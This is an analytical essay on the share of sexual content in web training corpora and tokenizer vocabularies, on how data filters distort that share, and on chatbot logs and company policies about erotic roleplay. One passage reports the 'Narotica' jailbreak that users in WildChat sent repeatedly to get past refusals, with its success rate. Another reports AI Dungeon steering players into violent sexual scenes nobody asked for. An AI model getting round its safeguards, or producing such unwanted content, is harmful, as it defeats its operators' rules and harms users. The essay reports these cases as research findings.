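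Small languages don't always have the most pornographic text. The 15 smallest languages checked in CCAligned, each with fewer than 6,000 sentence pairs, had no pornographic sentences. In OSCAR, a dataset of Common Crawl text sorted by language with little other filtering, French text was 5% pornographic, Dutch 4%, Spanish 3% and English 1%, while almost all the smaller languages had none. The average was 0.4% in mC4, the multilingual version of C4, whose makers removed pages containing words on a blocklist.

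Newer collections have lower rates of sexual content. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a hand check of 22 languages, most of which had between 0% and 3%. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), which covers the next version of the dataset, reports checks by native or fluent speakers in 23 languages. The speakers read an average of 348 documents per language, and the paper gives a range for the true share in each language. In 16 languages, including English at 0–2%, the top of the range was 2% or less. Only Finnish (2–4%) and Norwegian (2–7%), neither of which is a tiny language on the web, had ranges that clearly excluded zero.

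The most detailed recent audit covers the Slovak part of FineWeb2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb. Šuppa and colleagues gave an AI agent tools for searching 26.5 million documents and asked it to find systematic defects, without saying what they might be. For each defect, the agent wrote a rule that could be run on the whole corpus, and a native speaker then labelled a sample of the documents that matched the rule.

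Three of the rules picked out adult spam, each covering between 0.20% and 0.39% of documents. The speaker judged 83–100% of the labelled documents to be defective, meaning junk or not in Slovak, but not necessarily sexual. The rules also relied on a count of profane words, so they would miss well-written erotica. The 0.39% therefore measures only one kind of spam rather than all explicit Slovak text.

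This spam made up 0.53% of the older documents but only 0.06% of those from the eight newest crawls. Hugging Face processed the data from every year the same way, so a change in its filters can't explain the drop. The drop reflects how much spam reached the corpus, not what Slovak speakers wanted.

For Arabic, *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) used a multilingual version of the Nvidia classifier on a combination of existing filtered datasets. The classifier labelled 1.4 billion tokens as adult, or 0.8% of the total.

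### What a model's vocabulary reveals

OpenAI has not published the training data for GPT-4o, but anyone can inspect the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens into which it divides text. Developers usually build a vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes as tokens, finds the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is big enough. A long phrase becomes a token only if it was very common in the sample, and tokens added earlier were generally more common than those added later.

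Zhang and colleagues had six experts label GPT-4o's roughly 1,660 Chinese tokens of more than two characters. The experts classed 46.6% as "polluted", a category that included sexual, gambling and other spam phrases. Only 13.2% were sexual, while 27.7% were about gambling. Some sexual tokens look innocent, such as the words for "green grass", which are also the name of a pornography app. GPT-5 uses the same vocabulary.

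The 13.2% is a share of phrases, and the share of text could be far smaller. Spammers repeat the same phrase thousands of times, while ordinary writers vary their wording, so spam phrases are more likely to become tokens. Lists of popular search terms exaggerate sexual searching for much the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer the content of the training text from the vocabulary. They measured how a token's position in the vocabulary relates to its frequency in public datasets, then applied the result to GPT-4o. When they tested the method on mC4, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese data was polluted, while the true figure was 2.14%.

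One token in GPT-4o's vocabulary is the name of a Japanese pornography performer. Researchers estimated that web pages mentioning her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data, based on the token's position in the vocabulary and how often her name appears on such pages. To test the estimate, they added these pages to the Pile in that proportion and built a new vocabulary from the mixture. Her name landed at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The estimate is therefore plausible, but other mixtures of text might give the same position.

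They also report that the name appears 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello". Most of that difference seems to come from token length, because their formula multiplies each token's frequency by its length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two. The tokens are close together in the vocabulary, so the name was probably about as frequent as the greeting, which is still surprising.

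GPT-4o may also have been trained on less of this text than its vocabulary suggests. It correctly explained only 43.7% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88.0% of normal ones, and often failed even to repeat the polluted ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phrases appeared in the first stage of training but not in later ones. Alternatively, OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from raw text and removed much of the spam before training the model.

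Older OpenAI models such as GPT-4 have no polluted tokens, and V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has only six sexual ones. These low counts don't show that the companies' data was equally clean, because the number of polluted tokens also depends on the vocabulary's size and on how much Chinese text was used to build it.

### Which figures can be compared

| Corpus | Method | What a percentage counts | Sexual or explicit share | Source |
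|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, 2020 | Three or more listed words | 5.8 million English pages | 1.36% | Luccioni and Viviano |
| Common Crawl | GPT-4o as judge | 1 million English pages | 2.2% | Mendu and colleagues |
| C4 | GPT-4o as judge | 1 million English pages | 0.5% | Mendu and colleagues |
| FineWeb | GPT-4o as judge | 1 million English pages | 0.9% | Mendu and colleagues |
| The Pile | Sexual word list | Documents | Roughly 0.1% | *Zyda* |
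| CCAligned | Hand check | Sentence pairs, 65 languages | 5.3% (2.9% weighted by size) | Kreutzer and colleagues |
| OSCAR | Hand check | Sentences, 51 languages | 0.5% (1.6% weighted) | Kreutzer and colleagues |
| mC4 | Hand check | Sentences, 48 languages | 0.4% (0.1% weighted) | Kreutzer and colleagues |
| HPLT 2.0 | Hand check | Documents, 22 languages | 0–3% for most | *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset* |
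| HPLT 3.0 | Hand check | Documents, 23 languages | At most 2% for 16 | Oepen and colleagues |
| Slovak FineWeb2 | Rules written by an AI agent | 26.5 million documents | 0.20–0.39% per rule, spam only | Šuppa and colleagues |
| Arabic web text | Trained classifier | Tokens | 0.8% | *Mix, MinHash, and Match* |
| GPT-4o's vocabulary | Expert labels | Long Chinese tokens | 13.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
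| GPT-4o's Chinese data | Estimate from one token | Text from pages about one performer | About 0.5% | Zhang and colleagues |

The safest comparison is between Mendu and colleagues' three corpora, because the same judge applied the same definitions to samples of the same size. Their Common Crawl figure can also be compared with Luccioni and Viviano's, since both count English pages. Both figures are a little higher than the 1.1% that Stark found in search engine indexes in 2005 and 2006, but his categories were different and search engines choose their pages differently.

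The datasets Kreutzer and colleagues studied are harder to compare because the volunteers checked different languages in each. Most of the ranges in the HPLT 3.0 results overlap, so the order of the languages means little.

Comparing shares of documents, sentences and tokens requires knowing how long the explicit documents are. For example, the largest defect the Slovak audit found was a network of machine-generated pages with no particular connection to sex. These pages made up 5.3% of the documents but 12.3% of the words, because they were more than twice as long as the average document.

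## How publishing incentives and filters change the share

Publishers decide which pages go online, and developers delete most of those pages before training a model. Neither group is trying to represent what the public wants, so the share of explicit content in a corpus can change a great deal while people's behaviour stays the same.

### What publishers put online

A page that carries advertising breaks even once its visitors bring in as much as it cost to make. Suppose, with invented prices, that each view earns 0.2 cents, a writer charges $20 for a page, and a program makes one for a cent. The written page needs 10,000 views to break even, and the machine-made page needs five. A million views could therefore pay for 100 written pages or 200,000 machine-made ones, and a crawl that collected them all would hold 2,000 times as many pages in the second case.

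This is true of any subject, so it raises the explicit share only if pornography publishers make more cheap pages than others do. Some make a lot, as the Chinese and Slovak spam in the last section shows. But machine-made text can also lower the explicit share. Google's patent site, which translates foreign patents automatically, supplies more text to C4 than any other website. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, more than a tenth of the site's patents in C4 come from offices that require a language other than English. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a new corpus for which a filter for pages made from templates removed mainly advertising.

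Copying a page costs publishers even less. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes removing near-copies from 96 releases of Common Crawl, treating pages that were at least 75% similar as copies. Doing this within each release cut the text from about 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, so roughly 44% of it nearly repeated something else in the same release. The researchers had already removed known adult sites, so the figure doesn't show whether publishers copy explicit pages more than others.

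Removing duplicate pages can increase the share of junk in a dataset. When Penedo and colleagues also deleted pages that reappeared in later releases, they removed up to 90% of the text from the oldest ones. In a release from 2013, the remaining tenth had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords than the deleted text. This is probably because good pages stay online for years and appear in many releases, while spam pages disappear and so look unique. If much of the spam is sexual, this kind of cleaning could raise the share of explicit content.

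Video sites have the opposite effect, because a page with a huge audience may contain very little text. A 6,000-word erotic story with ten readers would add 100 times as much text to a corpus as a video page with a million views and a 60-word title and description. *Efficient filtering of adult content using textual information* (2015), which describes a filter for a search engine's index, reports that the filter failed mainly on sites without text. The same mismatch affects the whole web, where few of the 25 sites with the most text in C4 were among the 25 most visited.

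### C4's word list

Google made C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 release. Several of its filtering rules apply regardless of subject matter. They drop lines that lack closing punctuation or have fewer than three words, and pages with fewer than five sentences. A page of only video titles and tags would fail these tests whatever the videos showed. Such rules, together with checks for language and repetition, cut 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million.

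The next filter was the word list, which was originally made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions and includes "sex" and "porn". It removed 30 million pages, or 7.6% of pages, but those held 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 427 for those that remained, probably because long pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

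If 31% of the removed pages were largely sexual, as in the sample described in the last section, the list removed about 9 million sexual pages and 21 million others. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 0.5% of C4 is still sexually toxic, which is about 1.8 million pages. Together, these figures suggest that the list removed about five in six sexual pages. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined sexual pages differently.

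The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Many of the harmless pages about gay and lesbian people that it removed were about marriage or dating. The last section's figures for such pages come from a sample of only 50, but even the lower figure would be a lot of harmless pages to lose to a filter meant to remove obscenity.

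*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* also sorted pages by dialect, using software trained on tweets and American census data. The word list removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of what remained. Restoring the lost pages would raise that to about 0.11%, so most of the shortage has other causes. The crawl and the earlier rules may have left out such text, or software trained on tweets may not recognise it in web pages.

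### FineWeb's list of blocked addresses

Hugging Face took part of FineWeb's method from an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that RefinedWeb's makers identified adult pages only by their addresses, because filtering text with word lists removes legal and medical pages, and trained classifiers remove too much text from minorities. They used a public list of about 4.6 million addresses, nearly all adult sites. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), schools use the list to control internet access, and both people and programs add to it.

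The RefinedWeb paper reports that the list matched 6.04 million of 832 million pages, or 0.73%. The millions of blocked sites therefore supplied little more than one page each on average, presumably because many were defunct or had few links leading to them. This is another reason a count of adult sites is a poor guide to how much of a crawl is explicit.

Fewer than 100 sites were on the list by mistake, but they included blogging platforms and pop culture news sites with thousands of pages each, and they accounted for a significant part of what the list removed. RefinedWeb's makers found them by checking every address that matched more than 4,000 pages, so they would have missed smaller mistakes. The list also covers some social networks because their users post adult material, so blocking a network can remove many ordinary posts.

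RefinedWeb's second check looked for suspicious words in the addresses of unlisted sites. The word "porn" alone was enough to exclude a page, but a milder word such as "sex" counted only alongside another suspicious word. This keeps a sexual health clinic from being excluded just because its address contains "sex".

Mendu and colleagues classed 2.2% of pages in Common Crawl as sexually toxic, compared with 0.9% in FineWeb. Blocking addresses probably explains only part of this difference. If the blocklist removed 0.73% of pages and every one was sexual, about 1.5% of the remaining pages would still be toxic. Mendu and colleagues attribute some of the reduction to a word list, but Penedo and colleagues do not include one among the C4 rules they adopted. A more likely explanation is Penedo and colleagues' rules against pages with little punctuation, many repeated lines or mostly very short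 lines. These rules removed about 22% of the text in a test, and would catch video tags and keyword spam on any subject.

### Filters that choose what to keep

The filters described so far remove specified content and keep the rest. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) contrasts them with filters that keep only specified content. Such a filter can remove nearly all explicit text even if its designers never thought about sex.

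To build FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They trained a small classifier to imitate the scores and kept pages it scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Pornography would seldom score that high. General quality filters would probably remove much of it too, since *Data, Data Everywhere* rated most adult pages as low quality.

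Filters based on different ideas of quality produce very different corpora. Wettig and colleagues applied two filters to the same web text, 8.1% of which was entertainment. FineWeb-Edu's classifier reduced entertainment to 1.6% and raised health from 6.5% to 14.3%. The other filter, which favoured text resembling conversations with GPT-4, raised entertainment slightly to 8.8%. A naive learner would infer more than five times as much interest in entertainment from the second filtered corpus as from the first.

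### CLIP filtering in DataComp

Image datasets have a similar filter. DataComp, like LAION, used CLIP to keep pictures that matched their captions. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) tested this method on 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, DataComp's larger collection, and kept the 30% that matched best. DataComp had already removed the pairs that its NSFW classifiers flagged.

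CLIP filtering barely changed the share of pictures from adult sites. Hong and colleagues looked up the websites behind about 400,000 image-text pairs and found that 4,104 came from sites that Cloudflare labels NSFW, a category that here includes violence and extremism. The filter kept 1,038 of these, or 25%, and their share of all pairs fell from 1.03% to about 0.87%.

Explicit captions passed much less often. A manual check of the text from those sites found 211 explicit captions, of which only 11 passed the CLIP filter. This may be because publishers write much alt text to attract search engines, and a string of popular search terms may not describe the picture. Eleven is too few for a precise rate, but the contrast suggests that CLIP filtering depends more on how publishers write about explicit pictures than on which sites the pictures come from.

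CLIP also dropped some groups more than others:

- **Sexual minorities.** Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words.
- **Languages and countries.** English captions passed 48% of the time, which implies about 20% for all other languages combined. Pictures from websites in non-Western countries also tended to pass less often.
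- **Women, especially older women.** Among pictures with one face, those that software classed as male outnumbered those it classed as female by 42% before filtering and by 64% after. Below the age of 20 the pattern reversed, and boys' pictures passed less often than girls'.

Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification because the groups that lost the most pictures often had few to begin with. They caution that software guessed the age and gender of the people pictured. Some groups may also appear more often on websites with careful captions, in which case CLIP might be responding to the captions rather than the people.

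Captions that mentioned Latino or Asian people passed the filter more often if they also mentioned women than if they mentioned men, so the filter did not remove every kind of picture of women at a higher rate. This could preserve the link between "Latina" and pornography that Birhane and colleagues found in LAION-400M.

### The same demand, two shares

An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose 5% of all visits go to explicit pages. A crawl collects 10,000 pages, of which 1,500 are explicit: 100 video pages that get almost all the explicit visits, 200 erotic stories, and 1,200 spam pages that hardly anyone opens. A developer then applies four filters in turn.

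| Stage | Explicit pages | Other pages | Explicit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 1,500 | 8,500 | 15% |
| After blocking addresses | 610 | 8,450 | 6.7% |
| After removing copies | 200 | 5,800 | 3.3% |
| After a word list | 20 | 5,400 | 0.4% |
| After a quality filter | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Explicit sexual content gets 5% of visits throughout. A naive learner would conclude from the raw crawl that people are obsessed with sex, mostly because of pages that hardly anyone opened, and from the final corpus that they hardly care about it. The 15% is well above the share in English Common Crawl, but some languages in CCAligned had shares about that high.

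The word list also removes 400 other pages here, compared with 180 explicit ones. If many of the 400 were about same-sex marriage, the learner would also underestimate how much people care about that.

### The case for filtering and its cost

Developers filter web data because it usually makes models better. Penedo and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset. Using the educational subset raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Filters also remove spam and reduce abusive material, although Hong and colleagues warn that no automatic filter is guaranteed to remove all of it.

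The gains depend on the test. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, the FineWeb-Edu filter lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 57.5% to 56.0%. These results also don't show that removing sexual text in particular helps, because the filter removed many other things too. Filters aimed at toxic text have made some models less accurate, and *Data, Data Everywhere* suggests this is because well-written news about wars and protests can also score as toxic.

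Filters do much of their harm to the people whose text they remove. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* argues that models trained without text from and about minorities will work poorly for them, and recommends against using word lists at all. Lists of blocked web addresses seem better for keeping out pornography because they spare medical pages and most writing about gay people, but they let more explicit text through.

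Developers can make a filter's losses easier to judge by publishing the text it removes. The team that documented C4 released versions with and without the word-list filter, so anyone can check that a filter aimed at a small share of pages removed a fifth of the text.

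## What chatbot logs show about demand for erotic roleplay

Developers filter most explicit text out of their training data, but people still ask the resulting chatbots for it. In erotic roleplay, a user and a chatbot act out a sexual or romantic scene in character. Quoted figures for its share of chatbot use range from under 1% to over half. Both extremes count roleplay of every kind, most of it probably not sexual. The low figure is a share of messages sent from ordinary ChatGPT accounts, while the high one is a share of the tokens that one group of models processed on a single service.

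### How one scene can be 0.1% or 56%

The choice of unit matters even more for chatbots than for websites, because a language model usually receives the whole conversation again with each new message, and the company running it counts those tokens each time.

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot one question, and one other person sends it 50 messages in a roleplay scene. Every message is 100 tokens and every reply is 200, so each question uses 300 tokens. The first exchange of the scene also uses 300, but the second uses 600 because the model processes the first again, and the fiftieth uses 15,000. The scene uses 382,500 tokens in total, and the 1,000 questions use 300,000. The scene is therefore 0.1% of the conversations, 4.8% of the messages and 56% of the tokens. Some apps shorten or drop old messages, which reduces the scene's share of the tokens.

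### WildChat

Much of the public evidence comes from one dataset, *WildChat*. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave the public free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish what people typed. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses. Users had to consent twice but did not need an account.

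These users were not typical, because the chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for people who work with AI models, and links to them circulated on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues warn that anonymity may also have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration.

Comparing WildChat with other collections suggests how much this matters. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags sexual, violent and hateful text, on several sets of conversations. It flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample from a site where people compare rival models, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share. WildChat's rate was almost 40 times ShareGPT's. People are unlikely to post their erotic roleplay publicly, so ShareGPT probably errs in the opposite direction from WildChat, understating demand.

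Researchers have published three counts of the sexual content in WildChat, the first from the moderation tool. Zhao and colleagues write that 88.51% of the user messages it flagged were sexual, which works out to 5.4% of all user messages. An appendix gives 5.93% without stating what it is a percentage of. That figure doesn't match the 5.4% for user messages, and it can't be a share of the chatbot's replies, because the tool flagged only 5.18% of those for any reason.

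Both figures are probably too low. A second tool, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of user messages as toxic, and only 3.73% were flagged by both tools. When the researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic, so each tool had missed many that the other caught.

For the second count, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (*Consent in Crisis*, 2024) had GPT-4o label 1,000 random WildChat conversations by purpose. GPT-4o classified 12% as sexual roleplay, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

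Longpre and colleagues contrast the 12% with the web pages used to train models, where they say sensitive content makes up less than 1% of websites. Their table puts it at 1.1% of the 2,000 websites that supply the most text, and at 0.8% of the tokens in C4. But these datasets are filtered, as the researchers acknowledge, so the comparison is between what an unusual group of users asked for and what remained after filtering. The comparison still shows that a model's training data can be a poor guide to what people will ask of it. For example, news sites supplied nearly 40% of the text from C4's largest sources, but fewer than 1% of the conversations were about news.

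The third count comes from *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026), which used a language model to classify WildChat's English conversations by their first three exchanges. The model labelled 57,724 of 573,453 conversations as explicit, or 10%. To test it, the researchers labelled 300 conversations by hand. In that sample, 84% of the conversations the model called explicit were explicit (its precision), and it found 69% of the explicit ones (its recall).

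Those two rates can correct the 10%. If 84% of the flagged conversations were explicit, the model found about 48,500. If that was 69% of all the explicit conversations, there were about 70,000, or 12% of the English conversations. The match with Longpre and colleagues' 12% is partly luck, because their figure covers only sexual roleplay, in every language, while Gupta and colleagues counted any request for explicit material. The correction is also rough because a random sample of 300 would contain only about 37 explicit conversations.

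### The 2% who wrote most of the fiction

About 12% of WildChat conversations were explicit, but that share is weak evidence of how many users wanted explicit material. The best evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues' study of fiction, which they define broadly to include roleplay, fan fiction and erotica. Fiction made up 34% of the English conversations. About 27% of the fiction was explicit, and nine tenths of the explicit conversations were fiction.

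More than 80% of the fiction conversations came from 2% of users. The study estimates 10,082 users in total, which appears to count only people who requested fiction. If so, the 2% were about 200 people, who averaged more than 770 conversations each.

When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%. This drop is the clearest measurement in the chatbot studies of how much heavy users can distort a total.

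This correction covers fiction as a whole, and the corrected share of explicit conversations can't be calculated from it. If 27% of the remaining fiction were explicit, as in the full collection, explicit fiction would be about 1.9% of conversations. The share would be lower if the heaviest users wrote most of the erotica, and higher if they mostly wrote other things. The 7.1% figure is also not the share of people who ever asked for fiction, because someone with one story among ten conversations would probably be counted under one of the other nine.

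The number of users is an estimate, because WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses from the same state or region when their prompts were very similar, to avoid counting one person several times. This could also have merged strangers who had copied the same prompt from the web.

Heavy users also repeated themselves. Among people with at least two fiction conversations, an average of 42% of opening prompts were near-copies of earlier ones. The average was 69% for the top 2% of users and 85% for the ten most prolific. One person began almost the same story, based on a video game, thousands of times over several months.

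Gupta and colleagues think that many of these users enjoyed reading endless variations, but they also found signs of "re-rolling", or starting again until the result is good enough. The most prolific user would often submit one prompt many times and then continue from a particular reply, presumably one they liked. A naive learner would infer 21 times as much desire from 20 failed attempts and one success as from a story that came out right the first time.

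### Ordinary ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI has much better data on typical users. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and had a language model sort one message from each into one of 24 categories. Games and role play accounted for 0.4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. The games and role play category includes treating the chatbot as an "AI girlfriend", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*.

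None of the 24 categories is for sexual content, so the study can't show how much of it there was. The 0.4% includes ordinary games. A request for an erotic story could fall under "Write Fiction", which is in a different group of categories, and a question about sex could fall under health or relationships. Gupta and colleagues find it suspicious that usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content at all, and point out that the companies have little financial reason to publicise it.

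The sample also leaves out many of the conversations most likely to be sexual. For privacy and consistency, Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, logged-out users, and anyone who gave an age under 18. But someone who has just finished an erotic scene has an obvious reason to delete it, and someone who keeps asking for forbidden material may be banned.

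Even so, ChatGPT would need a very large number of missing sexual messages to match WildChat's level. If the sample contains no sexual messages, which is certainly an underestimate, the excluded messages would have to include about 14 sexual ones for every 100 messages in the sample to reach 12%. Most of the difference more likely comes from who uses each service and what they use it for.

Even a small share of ChatGPT messages is a large number. In June 2025, users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day, so 0.4% would be about 10 million a day, around four times as many as WildChat collected in 13 months.

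OpenAI has continued the series, but not in enough detail to update the 0.4% figure. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and describes only high-level topics. In a February report on the same project, OpenAI (2026) used seven broad groups. One of these, "self-expression", combined roleplay with greetings and talk about relationships in the earlier study.

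Chatterji and colleagues also labeled 100,000 WildChat messages with their categories and released the results. Anyone can therefore compare the two groups of users using the same categories, which would show how much of the difference in results comes from who the users are and how much comes from how the categories were defined.

### OpenRouter's 52%

The highest figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and other users access to more than 300 models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that roleplay accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open models processed there in mid-2025. Open models are models anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's. They handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and closed models handled the rest.

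Most of that roleplay did not carry a sexual label. Across all models, open and closed, nearly 60% of roleplay tokens fell under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under "Adult". The 52% figure covers only open models and the 15.4% figure covers all models, so multiplying them to get 8% does not give a reliable share for either group.

The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of adult roleplay as a share of all OpenRouter tokens. If open models processed a third of all tokens and 52% of those were roleplay, open-model roleplay was about 17% of the total. Closed models served 42% of roleplay in late 2025, so open models served the other 58%, and all roleplay was about 30% of tokens. If 15.4% of that was adult, adult roleplay was between 4% and 5% of all tokens. These inputs come from slightly different periods, and the category figures leave out text that the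 software couldn't classify.

The adult label probably misses a good deal of sexual roleplay. OpenRouter's software classifies a prompt from only its first 1,000 characters, and a roleplay prompt often begins by describing the character and setting, so a scene that becomes sexual much later could still be labeled a role-playing game. OpenRouter also classifies only about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who agreed to this in return for a discount. People who want to keep erotic conversations private may be less willing to agree.

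Counting tokens biases the figure in the opposite direction because long conversations count for more. These scenes would probably make up a much smaller share of conversations or people, but the study does not report either share. Token counts also inflate programming's share, since its prompts are often more than 20,000 tokens long.

| Where | Share | What it counts | Percentage of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
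| WildChat | 5.4% | Flagged as sexual | User messages | Zhao and colleagues |
| WildChat | 12% | Sexual roleplay | Conversations | Longpre and colleagues |
| WildChat, English | 10%, or about 12% corrected | Explicit requests | Conversations | Gupta and colleagues |
| ChatGPT | 0.4% | All games and role play | Messages | Chatterji and colleagues |
| OpenRouter, open models | 52% | All roleplay | Tokens | Aubakirova and colleagues |
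| OpenRouter, all models | 15.4% | Labelled adult | Roleplay tokens | Aubakirova and colleagues |

### Companion services

None of these collections covers the services that people use specifically for relationships with chatbots. One of the largest is Character.AI, where users write characters for themselves and others to talk to. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gathered descriptions of 5.8 million of these characters and analysed two English-language samples, the 1,468 most popular characters and 1,000 chosen at random. The description set up an intimate relationship with the user for 63% of the popular characters and 51% of the random ones.

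"Intimate" is a much broader category than "sexual". It includes husbands and girlfriends, but also a secret crush or a character whose creator described him as flirty. The study covers what creators wrote, not what happened in the conversations, and a description can lead to a chaste romance, an explicit scene or no conversation.

The two samples show that the number of characters is a poor measure of use. The median popular character had exchanged about 29 million messages with users and the median random one about 800, but each character counts once in its own sample. Intimate characters were more common among the popular ones, which suggests that they would make up more than 51% of use if each character counted in proportion to its messages.

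Sex is much less prominent on discussion forums. *Me and My Bot* (2026) examined Reddit posts by users of AI companions and found that sexual roleplay was the main topic of less than 8% of the posts about relationships with chatbots. Companionship and romance were each the main topic of about six times as many posts.

This is weak evidence that companion users have little interest in sex. Each post received only one topic, so a post about a loving relationship that included sex counted as companionship. People may also be less willing to tell strangers about a chatbot that arouses them than about one that comforts them. The study's claim is limited to what people post about.

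Forums are more useful than logs for learning how people feel about what they do. *Me and My Bot* reports that when the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, many users described it as a real loss, and the company partly reversed the change after they complained. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) found 23 posts about compulsive sexual use of chatbots, including one from a person who used Character.AI as a source of pornography. Some people wanted more erotic roleplay than a company would allow and others felt unable to stop, but the two groups' logs could look identical. People who write about addiction are not a random sample of users, so the 23 posts can't show how common the problem is.

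Kieserman and colleagues found a similar split over sexual content on Character.AI. Some Reddit users complained about characters becoming sexual when they didn't want it, while others complained that the filter blocked even kissing and cuddling. The logs of such chats therefore include sexual text that users didn't want and leave out text that they did.

### How demand moves between services

Each company's log shows only the demand that its own rules, prices and privacy terms attract.

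Some people keep trying after a chatbot refuses. In WildChat, many users tried jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. The most common one, called Narotica, asked for explicit interactive stories. Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users sent it 3,903 times, an average of about 18 times each. It worked 62% of the time, judging by whether moderation tools flagged the reply. A count of requests therefore includes many repeated attempts to get past a refusal.

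Counting flagged replies can also mislead, because a change in the model can look like a change in what people want. In April and May 2023, the tools flagged a larger share of the chatbot's replies in WildChat than of the users' messages. After OpenAI updated its models that June, the share of flagged replies dropped sharply, to below the share of flagged messages.

Other users go to a more permissive model. On OpenRouter, closed models handled about 70% of roleplay tokens in May 2025 and 42% by late 2025, and open models handled the rest. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract roleplay because they often have looser content filters and are easier to customise. Model quality also changed over those months, so filters may not explain the whole shift.

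As a result, logs from different models on the same service look as if they came from different populations. More than 80% of the tokens that Anthropic's Claude models processed on OpenRouter were for programming and technology. For DeepSeek's models, roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of tokens. The same person could use Claude to write code and DeepSeek to play out a romance. A naive learner with only one of the two logs would infer that this person cared only about software or only about romance.

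Price also affects where people go, because long scenes use many tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues put the median cost across categories of use at $0.73 per million tokens, and roleplay was at or below that. The 50-message scene described earlier would cost about 28 cents at the median price, and $2.80 with a model ten times as expensive. WildChat was free, even for GPT-4. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have attracted people with less money and people in countries where ChatGPT is not available.

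Privacy affects which of these conversations researchers can see. WildChat did not ask users for their names, but it published their conversations. ChatGPT requires an account to save conversations and lets people delete them. Gupta and colleagues describe newer services that write erotic stories to order and advertise themselves as private and unfiltered. People who want complete privacy can download an open model and run it on their own computers, where no company records the conversation. Aubakirova and colleagues say that people run small models this way more often than large ones, and that no central service can measure this use.

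## How developers decided whether to allow adult content

Companies set the rules on adult content that lead people to switch from one chatbot to another. OpenAI has changed its mind about allowing erotica several times since 2021, although it knew early on that many users wanted it. Other developers could see the same demand, and some decided differently.

### OpenAI's first ban

OpenAI noticed the demand for adult content before ChatGPT existed. In early 2021, its executives saw that much of the traffic from one business customer, the text adventure game AI Dungeon, was not safe for work, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Erotic roleplay was also common on OpenAI's interface for developers.

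People familiar with the matter told the Journal that AI Dungeon sometimes steered players into scenes of violent sexual exploitation unprompted, and turned tame sexual prompts into much more intense scenes. On the developer interface, a user who described a man and his daughter entering a room too often got a story about incest.

OpenAI removed AI Dungeon from its platform. OpenAI's moderation tools could not separate mainstream erotica from material it wanted to keep out, such as non-consensual scenes. Employees also feared that erotica would crowd out every other use. "We didn't want to be just an erotica company," one of them recalled. That fear only makes sense if they thought demand for erotica was very high.

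OpenAI first forbade erotic content in late 2021. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) is consistent with that date, as it lists new content guidelines on 15 November 2021. When OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later, it had trained the underlying model to refuse requests for erotic content.

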